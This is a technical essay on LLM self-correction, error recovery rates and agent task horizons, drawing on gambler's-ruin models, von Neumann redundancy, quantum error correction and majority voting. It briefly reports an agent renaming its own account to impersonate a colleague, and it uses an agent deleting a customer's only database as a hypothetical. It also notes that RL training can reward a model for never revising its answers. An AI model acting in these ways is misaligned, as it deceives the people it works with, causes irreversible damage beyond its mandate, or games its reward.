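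Models seemed to have more trouble finding errors than fixing them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, reported that models struggled to find even clear-cut logical mistakes, but did better on five reasoning tasks when they were told where the mistake was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating the first wrong step in a student's solution even when they were given a correct solution.

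In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate recorded corrections. The model learned to leave its answers nearly unchanged. What it learned about the recorded errors carried over poorly to the new errors it made itself, a problem also seen in programs that learn to drive by copying an expert.

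Ordinary reinforcement learning failed for another reason. A model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer first and never changing it. The team's method, SCoRe, prevents this in two stages. The first stage rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model, so there are still errors to correct. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

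Before this training, revising its answers lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of hard math problems from 52.6% to 41.4%. After the training, revising raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The effect of revision therefore went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from repairing more wrong answers. The share of wrong first answers that the model repaired rose from about 10% to 14.5%. Training raised this share more on programming problems, from 17% to 32% for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

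Unlike the debating models, SCoRe did better than retrying. With 32 solutions per math problem, a majority vote over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for revisions raised it by 10.5.

### Newer models and easily checked answers

Models from 2025 and 2026 more often improve their answers by rechecking them without outside help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models on several kinds of task. One was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. Another was to solve difficult reasoning problems with open-ended answers. The following rates come from the paper's counts of changed answers.

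| Model | Formulas: right at first | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Reasoning: right at first | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 6% | 17% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | 0.7% | 38% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 0% | 29% | 14% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | 0.5% | 35% | 22% | 7% |
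| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 100% | 0% | 81% | 9% | 0.5% |

On the formulas, a model can check its answer by substituting its values. All five models repaired at least half of their errors there and changed few right answers to wrong ones. On the reasoning problems, all five repaired less than a quarter of their errors, and three changed about a quarter of their right answers to wrong ones. The same model can therefore have very different recovery rates on different tasks.

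Some apparent repairs have nothing to do with reasoning. A scoring program marks a response wrong if it cannot find an answer in it, perhaps because the model ran out of space, and a second attempt may just state the same answer properly. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen and colleagues separated these cases from real changes of answer. Where the program could not read a sizable share of first answers, changes in readability generally affected accuracy more than changes of answer did. In five tests of two very large models, they found that revision raised accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but real changes of answer contributed nothing on balance.

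### Errors that models miss in their own work

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the necessary knowledge, or may have it and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, told these apart by planting the same error in two places: in a user's message, or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from giving 3 as the sum of 1 and 1 to real mistakes in long solutions. Tsui defined a model's blind spot as

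blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot for their own errors averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that overcame 60 of 100 errors in a user's text would overcome only about 21 of the same errors in its own.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot, so the models often had the knowledge they needed to correct it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to their training data. Ordinary fine-tuning examples are polished answers that rarely contain words such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median example contains 30 of these words in one collection and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning-model text shrank its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models had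 almost no blind spot.

Planted errors may be easier for models to fix than the errors they make themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Models' stated confidence is little help in finding their mistakes. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solve math problems and state their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5, given the correct solutions, identified the first wrong step in about 2,000 faulty attempts. Average stated confidence at that step was between 95% and 99.9%. Given one correct step and one wrong step, choosing the one with lower confidence would identify the wrong step 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

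Theron then changed the stated confidence at the wrong step to 10% and told the models to re-examine their work whenever the figure was below 50%. Three of the four reached the right answer in 33% to 39% of continuations, compared with 4% to 23% when the stated confidence was 95%. The fourth, Mistral 7B, barely improved. Theron concludes that failure to detect errors, rather than failure to repair them, holds these models back. But even when the text stated which step contained an error, leaving the model only to repair it, no model reached the right answer more than 43% of the time, on problems it had solved in other attempts.

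False alarms, which marked a correct step with low confidence, cut the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 76% to 53%. An error detector is therefore useful only if enough of its alarms are true. Under these instructions, Theron puts the minimum share of true alarms at 28% for Qwen2.5 7B, 59% for Llama and 81% for Mistral.

Detecting mistakes reliably becomes harder as agents improve, because when mistakes are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Take a detector that flags 90% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones. Two thirds of its alarms are true if one step in ten is wrong, but only 15% are true if one step in a hundred is wrong.

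An error can also affect a model without the model acting on it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced "the" with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", while 19 open models were writing their answers. Every model's predictions of the next words became less certain after the swap. Yet the models commented on the odd word in only 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model, and said that a word had been substituted in fewer than one reply in a thousand. When they commented, they typically blamed a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question, which is a failure of localization. These substitutions were harder to recover from than an ordinary slip because the program also replaced every later "the", including those in the models' attempts to correct themselves.

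### Why weaker models can repair a larger share of their errors

A model that solves more problems can still repair a smaller share of its errors. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex problems from a set of grade-school math questions, then asked each model to check the solutions it had got wrong. DeepSeek's chat model solved 94% of the problems at first and repaired 5 of its 30 errors, or 17%. GPT-3.5 solved 66% and repaired 27% of its 168 errors. Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and repaired 29% of its 148.

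Thirty errors is a small sample, and the confidence intervals overlap, with DeepSeek's running from 6% to 35%. The difference could still be real, and Li's error depth hypothesis is a good explanation for it. Under this hypothesis, a strong model no longer makes the easy mistakes, so its remaining errors are the hard ones. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, and most of DeepSeek's other errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning wrongly about it. Rereading a solution can expose an arithmetic slip, but a model that has misunderstood the question is likely to misunderstand it again. The models classified their own errors, so these percentages are rough.

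A stronger model can repair a smaller share of its errors than a weaker one, even if both are equally good at repairing each kind. Suppose that both repair 40% of slips and 10% of misunderstandings. A weaker model that makes 60 slips and 40 misunderstandings would repair 28% of its errors, while a stronger model that makes 6 slips and 24 misunderstandings would repair 16%.

Giving different models the same errors removes this distortion, and larger models then tend to do better. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning. Success rates fell by an average of 78.1% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 41.7% for larger ones, excluding DeepSeek's R1, which lost little. But in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), larger reasoning models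 had more trouble than smaller ones recovering after researchers inserted short irrelevant passages.

The figures from Stav and colleagues only partly fit the explanation. Gemini 3 Pro, by far the strongest of their models, repaired the smallest share of its errors on the open-ended reasoning problems but all of its few errors on the formulas. When checking is easy, a problem's difficulty doesn't make its errors hard to find.

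The length of task an agent can complete depends on the errors that remain after checking. DeepSeek, the stronger model, had 25 wrong answers left, compared with 105 for Claude 3 Haiku and 123 for GPT-3.5. A model's recovery rate, r, can therefore fall while its horizon grows. The rate depends on both the model and the mix of errors it makes, and training that removes the easy errors changes that mix.

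### From single answers to agents

The recovery rates in these studies are poor estimates of r for an agent on a long task. Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. More importantly, a model reviewing a single answer can usually consult only the knowledge that produced it. An agent can run the program, query the database or compare records with the originals. These external checks can give it a much higher recovery rate than the same model working from memory.

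Single answers are also easier to correct for other reasons. Researchers tell the model to review its work right after it answers, while an agent in a 500-step migration has to decide for itself when to check. The answer is also short and still in the model's context, but an agent may have to trace a fault to a decision made hundreds of steps earlier. In the meantime, the agent's own mistakes can lead to more mistakes through self-conditioning. These studies also reveal little about completion judgment, because the researchers usually fix the number of rounds.

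A late correction does no harm when the task is to answer a question, because the model can always write a new answer. But in the migration, a correction comes too late once the agent has deleted the old database.

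## Whether recovery produces a true threshold

How much an agent's horizon gains from better recovery depends on how much effort repairs take and what happens to unrepaired errors. The three simple models below make different assumptions about both. Only the last has a level of ability above which the chance of success does not fall towards zero as tasks get longer.

### Model 1: free repair

Suppose an agent repairs a share r of its errors immediately and at no cost, while every other error ruins the task. A step is then fatal only if the agent gets it wrong and also fails to repair it, which has a probability of ε(1 − r). Putting this product in place of ε in the no-repair formula gives

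P(n) = (1 − ε(1 − r))^n

H ≈ ln 2 / (ε(1 − r))

For an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong, the formula gives these horizons:

| Recovery rate (r) | Fatal steps | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 |

As with accuracy per step, H rises steeply as r approaches 100%, but there is no threshold. Halving the share of errors left unrepaired doubles the horizon from any starting point, whether r rises from 0% to 50% or from 99.8% to 99.9%. Halving ε also doubles the horizon, so in this model making fewer errors can extend the horizon just as well as recovering from them.

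For every r below 100%, success still falls towards zero as tasks get longer, so the horizon is infinite only if the agent repairs every error. With r at 99.9%, the agent completes 99% of 1,000-step tasks, 37% of 100,000-step tasks and almost no million-step tasks.

Measured recovery rates are well short of that. In *ReflectPO* (2026), an AI judge examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two tests of tool use. The model recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps, which would lengthen its horizon by only 23%. *SkillHorizon* (2026) found higher rates when it measured how often five models met a goal within seven further checks after failing one. The average was 88% on the smallest workloads and 73% on the largest, which were about 16 times as big. In the free-repair model, the first figure would multiply the horizon by about eight and the second by less than four. A recovery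 rate measured on short tasks can therefore overstate how well agents will do on long ones.

Repairs can also spoil correct steps. If s is again the share spoiled, the chance of a fatal step becomes ε(1 − r) + (1 − ε)s. Even a small s limits how long the horizon can get. With ε at 1% and s at 0.1%, an agent that repairs all of its original errors has a horizon of only 700 steps.

A model can spoil correct work much more often than that. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had the small model Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them (7.8%), and 100 when the prompt also included material from another model.

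Reitich also derives the point at which checking spoils as many correct steps as it repairs wrong ones. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs 90% of its errors gains from checking only if it spoils fewer than about 0.9% of its correct steps. This is a true threshold, but it determines only whether checking helps, and an agent that gains from checking can still have a short horizon.

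Repeated checking doesn't remove the ceiling. According to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), accuracy under repeated revision levels off at r / (r + s), in the notation used here. If r is 90% and s is 0.1%, that limit is 99.89% per step. The agent would have a horizon of about 350 steps with one round of checking and about 620 with unlimited rounds.

Errors in real tasks often cause damage only after a delay. Wang and colleagues, who traced the faults in 95 failed runs, model this delay with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of cleaning up the contamination, it cleans up 25 out of every 30 contaminations before they cause failure, so r is 83%.

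This ability to clean up errors raises the calculated chance of surviving 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. Under the same assumptions, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 1%. The delay gives the agent more chances to repair an error, but it doesn't create a threshold.

### Model 2: costly repair

Now suppose each repair takes c steps of extra work, and those steps can go wrong and need repairs of their own. Let W be the average amount of work per planned step. Every planned step takes one unit of work. With probability εr it also leads to a repair of c steps, each of which takes W units on average. Therefore

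W = 1 + εrcW

W = 1 / (1 − εrc)

The expected work becomes infinite when εrc reaches 1, where ε is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors the agent tries to repair, and c is the average number of steps in a repair. At that point, each step creates, on average, one more step of repair. Epidemics have the same kind of threshold, since an infection can keep spreading if each case causes more than one new case. If ε is 1% and r is 90%, the threshold is reached when a repair takes about 111 steps.

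Costly repairs also give silent errors more opportunities to occur. Let x be the chance that a planned step, together with all the repair work it leads to, leaves no silent error behind. Either the step is right, or the agent notices the error and completes c repair steps that all turn out well:

x = (1 − ε) + εr · x^c

The 50% horizon is then ln 2 / −ln x. Solving this numerically for the same agent gives

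| Steps per repair (c) | Work per planned step (W) | 50% horizon (planned steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 680 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 570 |
| 100 | 10 | 176 |
| 111 | close to the limit | 150 |
| 200 | no finite average | 83 |

This model does contain a threshold, but it applies to the amount of work an agent does. The horizon doesn't change abruptly when repairs reach 111 steps, because silent errors have already made long tasks unlikely to succeed. Noticing more errors can push an agent past the threshold. If repairs take 105 steps, an agent that notices 90% of its errors does 18 times the planned work on average, and if it notices all of them, the average is infinite.

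Typical repairs are much shorter. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found a median recovery time of two steps for each model it tested. The longest recoveries took 48 steps on websites and 78 on other computer tasks. The average matters more than the median because a few long repairs can account for most of the work. But even if one repair in twenty took 78 steps and the rest took two, the average would be about six, and the agent would do only 5% or 6% more work than planned.

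Agents could be closer to the threshold if they make more errors during repairs than in ordinary work. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of this gap probably arises because edits that fail once tend to be harder. If an agent errs on 5% of its repair steps and notices 90% of those errors, the critical repair length drops to 22 steps, no matter how rarely it errs in ordinary work.

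### Model 3: progress and setbacks

In the last model, no single error is fatal. Each move either completes one more step of the task, with probability p, or undoes one, with probability q = 1 − p. The agent succeeds when it gets n steps ahead of where it started and fails if it falls K steps behind.

Mathematicians call this problem gambler's ruin. A gambler wins or loses a dollar at a time and stops on reaching a target or running out of money. Sigman (2009) derives the solution in *Gambler's Ruin Problem* by looking one move ahead. Let P_i be the chance of success when the agent is i steps away from failure, so that it starts at i = K and succeeds at i = n + K. Its next move takes it to i + 1 or i − 1, which means that

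P_i = p · P_(i+1) + q · P_(i−1)

Since p and q add up to 1, this rearranges to

P_(i+1) − P_i = (q/p) · (P_i − P_(i−1))

Each extra step of distance from failure therefore raises the chance of success by q/p times as much as the step before it. The chance is 0 at i = 0 and 1 at i = n + K. Adding up the gains as a geometric series gives the chance of success from the start:

P = (1 − (q/p)^K) / (1 − (q/p)^(n+K))

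If p is exactly 1/2, every gain is the same size and the formula becomes P = K / (n + K). For an agent that fails if it falls 10 steps behind, the results are

| Chance of progress per move (p) | Success with 20 steps to go | Success with 1,000 steps to go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.03% | practically zero |
| 0.49 | 21% | practically zero |
| 0.50 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.51 | 47% | 33% |
| 0.55 | 87% | 87% |
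| 0.60 | 98% | 98% |

Here p = 1/2 is a true threshold. Above it, the term (q/p)^(n+K) approaches zero as the task gets longer, and the chance of success settles at 1 − (q/p)^K. At or below it, the chance of success falls to zero. The fourth premise of the argument about recovery holds when p is 0.6, because the agent is practically as likely to complete 1,000 steps as 20. The agent is in danger mainly at the start, before it has built up a lead, because to fail later it would have to lose everything it has gained and 10 steps more.

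The threshold is harder to see on short tasks. As p passes 1/2, success rises gradually on the 20-step task but goes from almost zero to a third on the 1,000-step task. The 50% horizon, H, becomes infinite slightly above the threshold because the agent also has to survive the risky start. When K is 10, H is 10 steps at p = 0.5, 29 steps at p = 0.515, and infinite from just above p = 0.517. Progress is slow near the threshold, with the agent making about fifty moves for each step it gains at p = 0.51, compared with about five at p = 0.6.

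Real errors rarely set an agent back exactly one step. Sigman notes that any random walk that moves upward on average eventually climbs without limit, so the threshold generalizes to other sizes of setback. If an agent errs on a share ε of its moves and each error sets it back L steps, it advances on average as long as εL is less than 1 − ε. When ε is 1%, L must be less than 99 steps. The costly-repair model gives nearly the same limit, 100 steps, for an agent that notices every error. In both models, errors must not create work faster than the agent can complete it.

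By this standard, an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong and needs a few steps to repair each error is already far above the threshold. If the progress-and-setback model described its tasks well, the agent would succeed almost as often on long tasks as on short ones. But current agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so something the model leaves out must be limiting them, such as errors they never detect, errors they cannot undo or steps they cannot do.

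### How fragile the threshold is

Even a small risk of unrecoverable error makes the horizon finite again. Suppose p is 0.6 and K is 10, but each move also has a 0.01% chance of ruining the task. The horizon then drops from infinity to about 1,350 steps. The agent makes about five moves per step gained, so in a task of that length it takes this risk thousands of times. Its chance of success therefore keeps falling as tasks get longer, instead of levelling off at 98%.

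The result also depends on letting the agent use all its past progress as a safety margin. Suppose instead that it fails whenever it falls 10 steps below the furthest point it has reached. This might describe an agent that gets hopelessly confused once ten wrong steps have piled up, however much good work came before them. Its chance of completing the next step before such a collapse is then

(1 − (q/p)^K) / (1 − (q/p)^(K+1))

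With p at 0.6, the agent has a 99.4% chance of getting through each new step, which gives it a horizon of 118 steps. With a larger margin that lets it survive a slide of up to 20 steps, the horizon is about 6,900 steps. This growth is steep, but it isn't a threshold, because the success rate still falls toward zero as tasks get longer.

Setbacks can also come in runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks and estimated that one step away from the usual path to a solution raises the chance that the next step is also off the path by 22.7 percentage points. If setbacks followed this pattern, there would still be a threshold, but an agent would gain ground only if its chance of a setback after a successful move were below about 39%, rather than 50%. But the paper also describes recovery as less likely the further an agent strays, so past some point a setback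 could become permanent. A step off the usual path is not always a mistake, so these figures are only a rough guide to p.

### Published theories of recovery

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves a result closely related to the progress-and-setback result. A language model writes a text piece by piece while a checker estimates how promising the unfinished text is, and the estimates can be wrong by up to a constant factor. If the model can only add text, small errors in the estimates build up. For example, if the model should choose evenly among all strings of the letters a and b, but the checker slightly overrates any string that ends in a, the model writes too many a's. Its choices become less even as the strings get longer.

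The algorithm lets the model erase its latest piece of text as well as add a new one. A piece that is rated too highly is more likely to be added but also more likely to be erased, and the two effects cancel out. Finished texts therefore appear with almost exactly the right frequencies, however long they are. The work required provably grows no faster than roughly the cube of the length, so a text ten times as long takes up to about a thousand times the work. A small change to the algorithm would reduce the cube to a square, or about a hundred times the work. The proof relies on an exact check of the finished text and on the freedom to erase anything, but an agent that deletes a customer's only database has no such check and cannot undo the deletion.

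Recovery also depends on how far back a model can go. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) examined a model at points where it was about to make a mistake. When the model simply continued, it completed 33% of the texts correctly. Erasing the last token before continuing raised this to 37%, and erasing the last eight raised it to 79%. The problem had usually begun several tokens before the visible mistake, so an agent that undoes only its latest step may repeat the error.

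In *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026), Vuddanti and Chittiprolu propose a measure called Expected Recovery Regret, the average extra loss an agent suffers compared with the best possible way of recovering from failed tool calls. They estimate it from an efficiency score E, which combines the success rate R with the cost C of the run:

E = R / (1 + 0.5C)

regret ≈ (1 − E) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ makes later losses count for less. The paper sets γ to 0.9, so a loss 50 steps ahead has only about 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one. This makes the measure unsuitable for judging whether agents still succeed on very long tasks.

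Vuddanti and Chittiprolu also describe a "phase transition" in recovery. It occurs when the cost of recovery varies so much between runs that their formula stops predicting regret, so it marks a limit of the formula rather than a level of ability at which agents start to succeed. In their tests on models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, predicted and observed regret matched to within 5%. This match is weak evidence for the formula, because they define observed regret relative to the best method they tested but report a regret of 1.87 for that method, when it should be zero.

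*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a different kind of threshold, a level of capability below which models fail at both short and long tasks. Above it, results vary more as tasks get longer. A model could cross this threshold by learning to do the individual steps, without getting better at recovering from errors. The paper also argues that correlated errors make failure exponentially more likely as tasks get longer. That cannot be true in general, because the paper's lower bound on the chance of failure eventually exceeds 100%, and clustered errors can raise the success rate.

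### Which model fits a task

An undetected error is fatal if it affects the result, even if one line would fix it. Tasks with many such errors behave like the free-repair model. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median gap between a fault and its visible effect was two thirds of the run. Evidence of the error had appeared before the failure in 72% of the runs, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it is weak evidence of how often agents recover, but it shows that an agent can have evidence of an error and still not notice the error.

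Once an error has surfaced, the agent must still be able to undo it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Wiping the agent's memory of these steps would not have restored the account's name. Wang and colleagues judged that returning an agent to its earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

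Software can make more errors reversible. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentRewind*, a system that saves matching snapshots of an agent's context and of the environment it controls. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try again, using what it learned from the failed attempt. Success rates were higher than with the methods they compared it to. In effect, such a system moves tasks away from the free-repair model and towards the progress-and-setback model, but only for changes inside the environment it controls, so it cannot undo a sent email, for example.

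The work lost to each error must also stay bounded as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent attempts a 500-step task with an ε of 1%, can detect errors only through a reliable test at the end, and starts over whenever the test fails. It would need 152 attempts on average, or about 76,000 steps of work. If it could run such a test every 50 steps and return to the last good snapshot, it would need about 830 steps. Doubling the task's length would raise the work to about 23 million steps without snapshots, but would only double it with them.

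Most long tasks combine several of these conditions. In the database migration, the agent can rewrite and rerun the conversion program repeatedly, but it can delete the old database only once. If one step in a hundred is irreversible, and the agent gets 1% of those steps wrong but eventually repairs every other error, its horizon is about 6,900 steps. Halving the number of irreversible steps would double the horizon, while faster repairs would save work without lengthening the horizon.

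## Redundancy, and the errors it cannot remove

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by having several parts do the same job and comparing the results. This practice, called redundancy, has a true threshold. Adding copies can make the whole machine as reliable as anyone wants, but only if each part errs rarely enough. Voting among many responses from a language model works in much the same way, and one model has completed a million steps without an error by using it. But voting can't remove a mistake that most of the responses share.

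### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a computer could work if any of its components might fail. He assumed that each component gives the wrong output with probability ε, whatever the others do. In a long chain of such components, errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss.

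The lectures, which appeared in print in 1956, begin with a simple remedy. Three copies of a circuit do the same calculation, and another component passes on the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority component can fail as well, so the error rate after the vote is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose the results then go through further rounds of voting. If ε is 1%, an initial error rate of 20% falls to 11%, then 4.4%, then 1.6%, and settles just above 1%. If ε is 20%, the same initial rate rises to 26%, then 30%, and approaches 50%. The threshold is ε = 1/6. Above it, the voting components add errors faster than the votes remove them.

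Protecting a whole circuit this way is harder. Von Neumann's proof required ε to be below 0.73%, and the number of components roughly tripled with each extra layer of the calculation. At 160 layers, the machine would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components. Its output could also never be more reliable than its last component.

His second design avoids both problems by replacing each wire with a bundle of thousands. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, a restoring stage switches most of the stray wires to match the majority. This works if ε is below about 1.07%. At an ε of 0.5%, bundles of 1,000 wires malfunction in about 3% of operations, and bundles of 10,000 wires in fewer than one in a billion.

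The calculation depends on errors being independent. Von Neumann shuffled the wires between stages because errors that kept returning to the same place could build up. Without shuffling, he warned, it may happen that "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them". This resembles self-conditioning in language models. He also called it unrealistic to assume that a component's error rate stays the same regardless of its inputs and history.

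### The threshold theorem for quantum computers

Quantum computers depend on error correction even more, because their basic units of information, qubits, are much less reliable than transistors. Aharonov and Ben-Or, in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*, proved that a quantum computation of any length can run reliably if the error rate of each part is below a fixed threshold. The extra hardware and time grow only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size.

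An error-correcting code spreads one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The code's distance, d, is a measure of how much redundancy it has. According to *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025), the logical error rate should vary in proportion to

(p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate and p_th the threshold. If p is half the threshold, raising d by two halves the logical error rate. If p is twice the threshold, the same change doubles it, so the extra qubits do harm.

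Experiments have now achieved error rates below the threshold. Google's quantum computing group reported in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) that raising the code's distance by two cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. But bursts of correlated errors, which occurred about once an hour, limited the performance of simpler codes that the group tested at distances of up to 29.

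Such bursts can even remove the threshold. *Rare Events and Griffiths Phases in Topological Quantum Error Correction* (2024) analyses events, such as cosmic rays, that briefly raise the error rate across a whole code. In the two-dimensional toric code, a standard design, the threshold disappears if the error rate during these events exceeds the level the code could otherwise tolerate. Error correction therefore requires errors to be largely independent across different parts of the machine, as well as rare on average.

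### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied redundancy to a language model playing the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). The team counted a single wrong move as failure.

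They split the task into individual moves and used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, for each response. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model returned the next move and the resulting positions. Since no call included the earlier responses, earlier mistakes could not build up in the model's context.

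For each move, the system collected responses until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. About one in a thousand short responses was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than 700 tokens.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This took more than 3.1 million calls because each move needed at least three responses. With one response per move and an error rate of one in a thousand, the 50% horizon would have been 693 moves. Small models were a good choice because their error rates on single moves were comparable to those of more expensive reasoning models. Choosing GPT-4.1-mini over the other proprietary candidates saved thousands of dollars.

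### The voting formula

Suppose a response is right with probability p, and every wrong response gives the same wrong answer. Voting stops when one answer leads by k. If the right answer wins after m wrong votes, there are m + k right ones, so that sequence of votes has probability p^(m+k) · (1 − p)^m. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(m+k) · p^m. The first probability is (p / (1 − p))^k times the second.

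This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it also gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. Converting odds to a probability gives

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The progress-and-setback model gives the same formula if success means getting k steps ahead and failure means falling k steps behind.

With p at 0.9, the wrong answer wins about one vote in 4.8 million at k = 7 and one in 43 million at k = 8. A run of 1,048,575 moves therefore succeeds about 80% of the time at k = 7 and 98% at k = 8. Voting at k = 8 takes an average of about ten responses per move. Raising k by one keeps the success rate about the same for a task nine times as long.

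With two possible answers, voting has a threshold at p = 1/2. If p is 0.4, the right answer wins only 23% of the time at k = 3 and 4% at k = 8, so more voting makes the result worse. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the responses if the wrong responses are split among several answers. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that the right answer only has to be more likely than each alternative by a fixed margin. The number of responses needed per step then grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

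Small steps keep voting affordable. If each response covered 100 moves, with 90% accuracy on each move, almost no response would get every move right. The cost formula in the Hanoi paper implies that the task would cost more than 20,000 times as much.

The threshold for voting applies to accuracy on a single step, not to recovery after an error. In the Hanoi experiment, voting lowered the per-step error rate, ε, but the recovery rate, r, stayed at zero because no call detected or repaired an earlier mistake. If voting had selected a wrong move, later calls would have continued from the wrong positions.

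### What the experiment left out

The prompt supplied the whole strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code could do the same, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can find one.

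In most long tasks, the agent has to work out the steps as it goes. Good answers to an open-ended question also rarely match word for word, which makes votes harder to count. The team tried a more general system in which GPT-4.1-mini also proposed and voted on ways to split up multiplication problems. It solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is only a small step towards planning, because there are well-known ways to break multiplication into parts.

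Splitting a task among agents does not by itself create redundancy. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the branches of an error-correcting circuit carry copies of the same information, while agents in a team usually work on different subtasks. If one agent writes the conversion program for a database and another connects the company's billing software, both parts have to work for the task to succeed.

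Even in the Hanoi experiment, errors were not fully independent. More moves had wrong answers in both first votes than chance would explain, though discarding suspect responses removed some of these cases. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting before the right answer won. In the wrong responses that the team published, the model had read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end. Two of these responses proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting positions differently, so they counted as votes for different answers.

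### How often models make the same mistakes

Forecasts of what voting can achieve often assume independent errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates that five agents with an error rate of 5% each would reach a wrong majority only 0.12% of the time, and that 13 agents would do so less than four times in a million. Measurements suggest that such figures are far too optimistic when different models vote on questions that require knowledge or judgment.

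*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Part of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. If the pattern holds, better models will make fewer errors, but voting will remove a smaller share of them.

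Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, such as whether one implies the other. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.39. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information as N correlated ones is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)φ)

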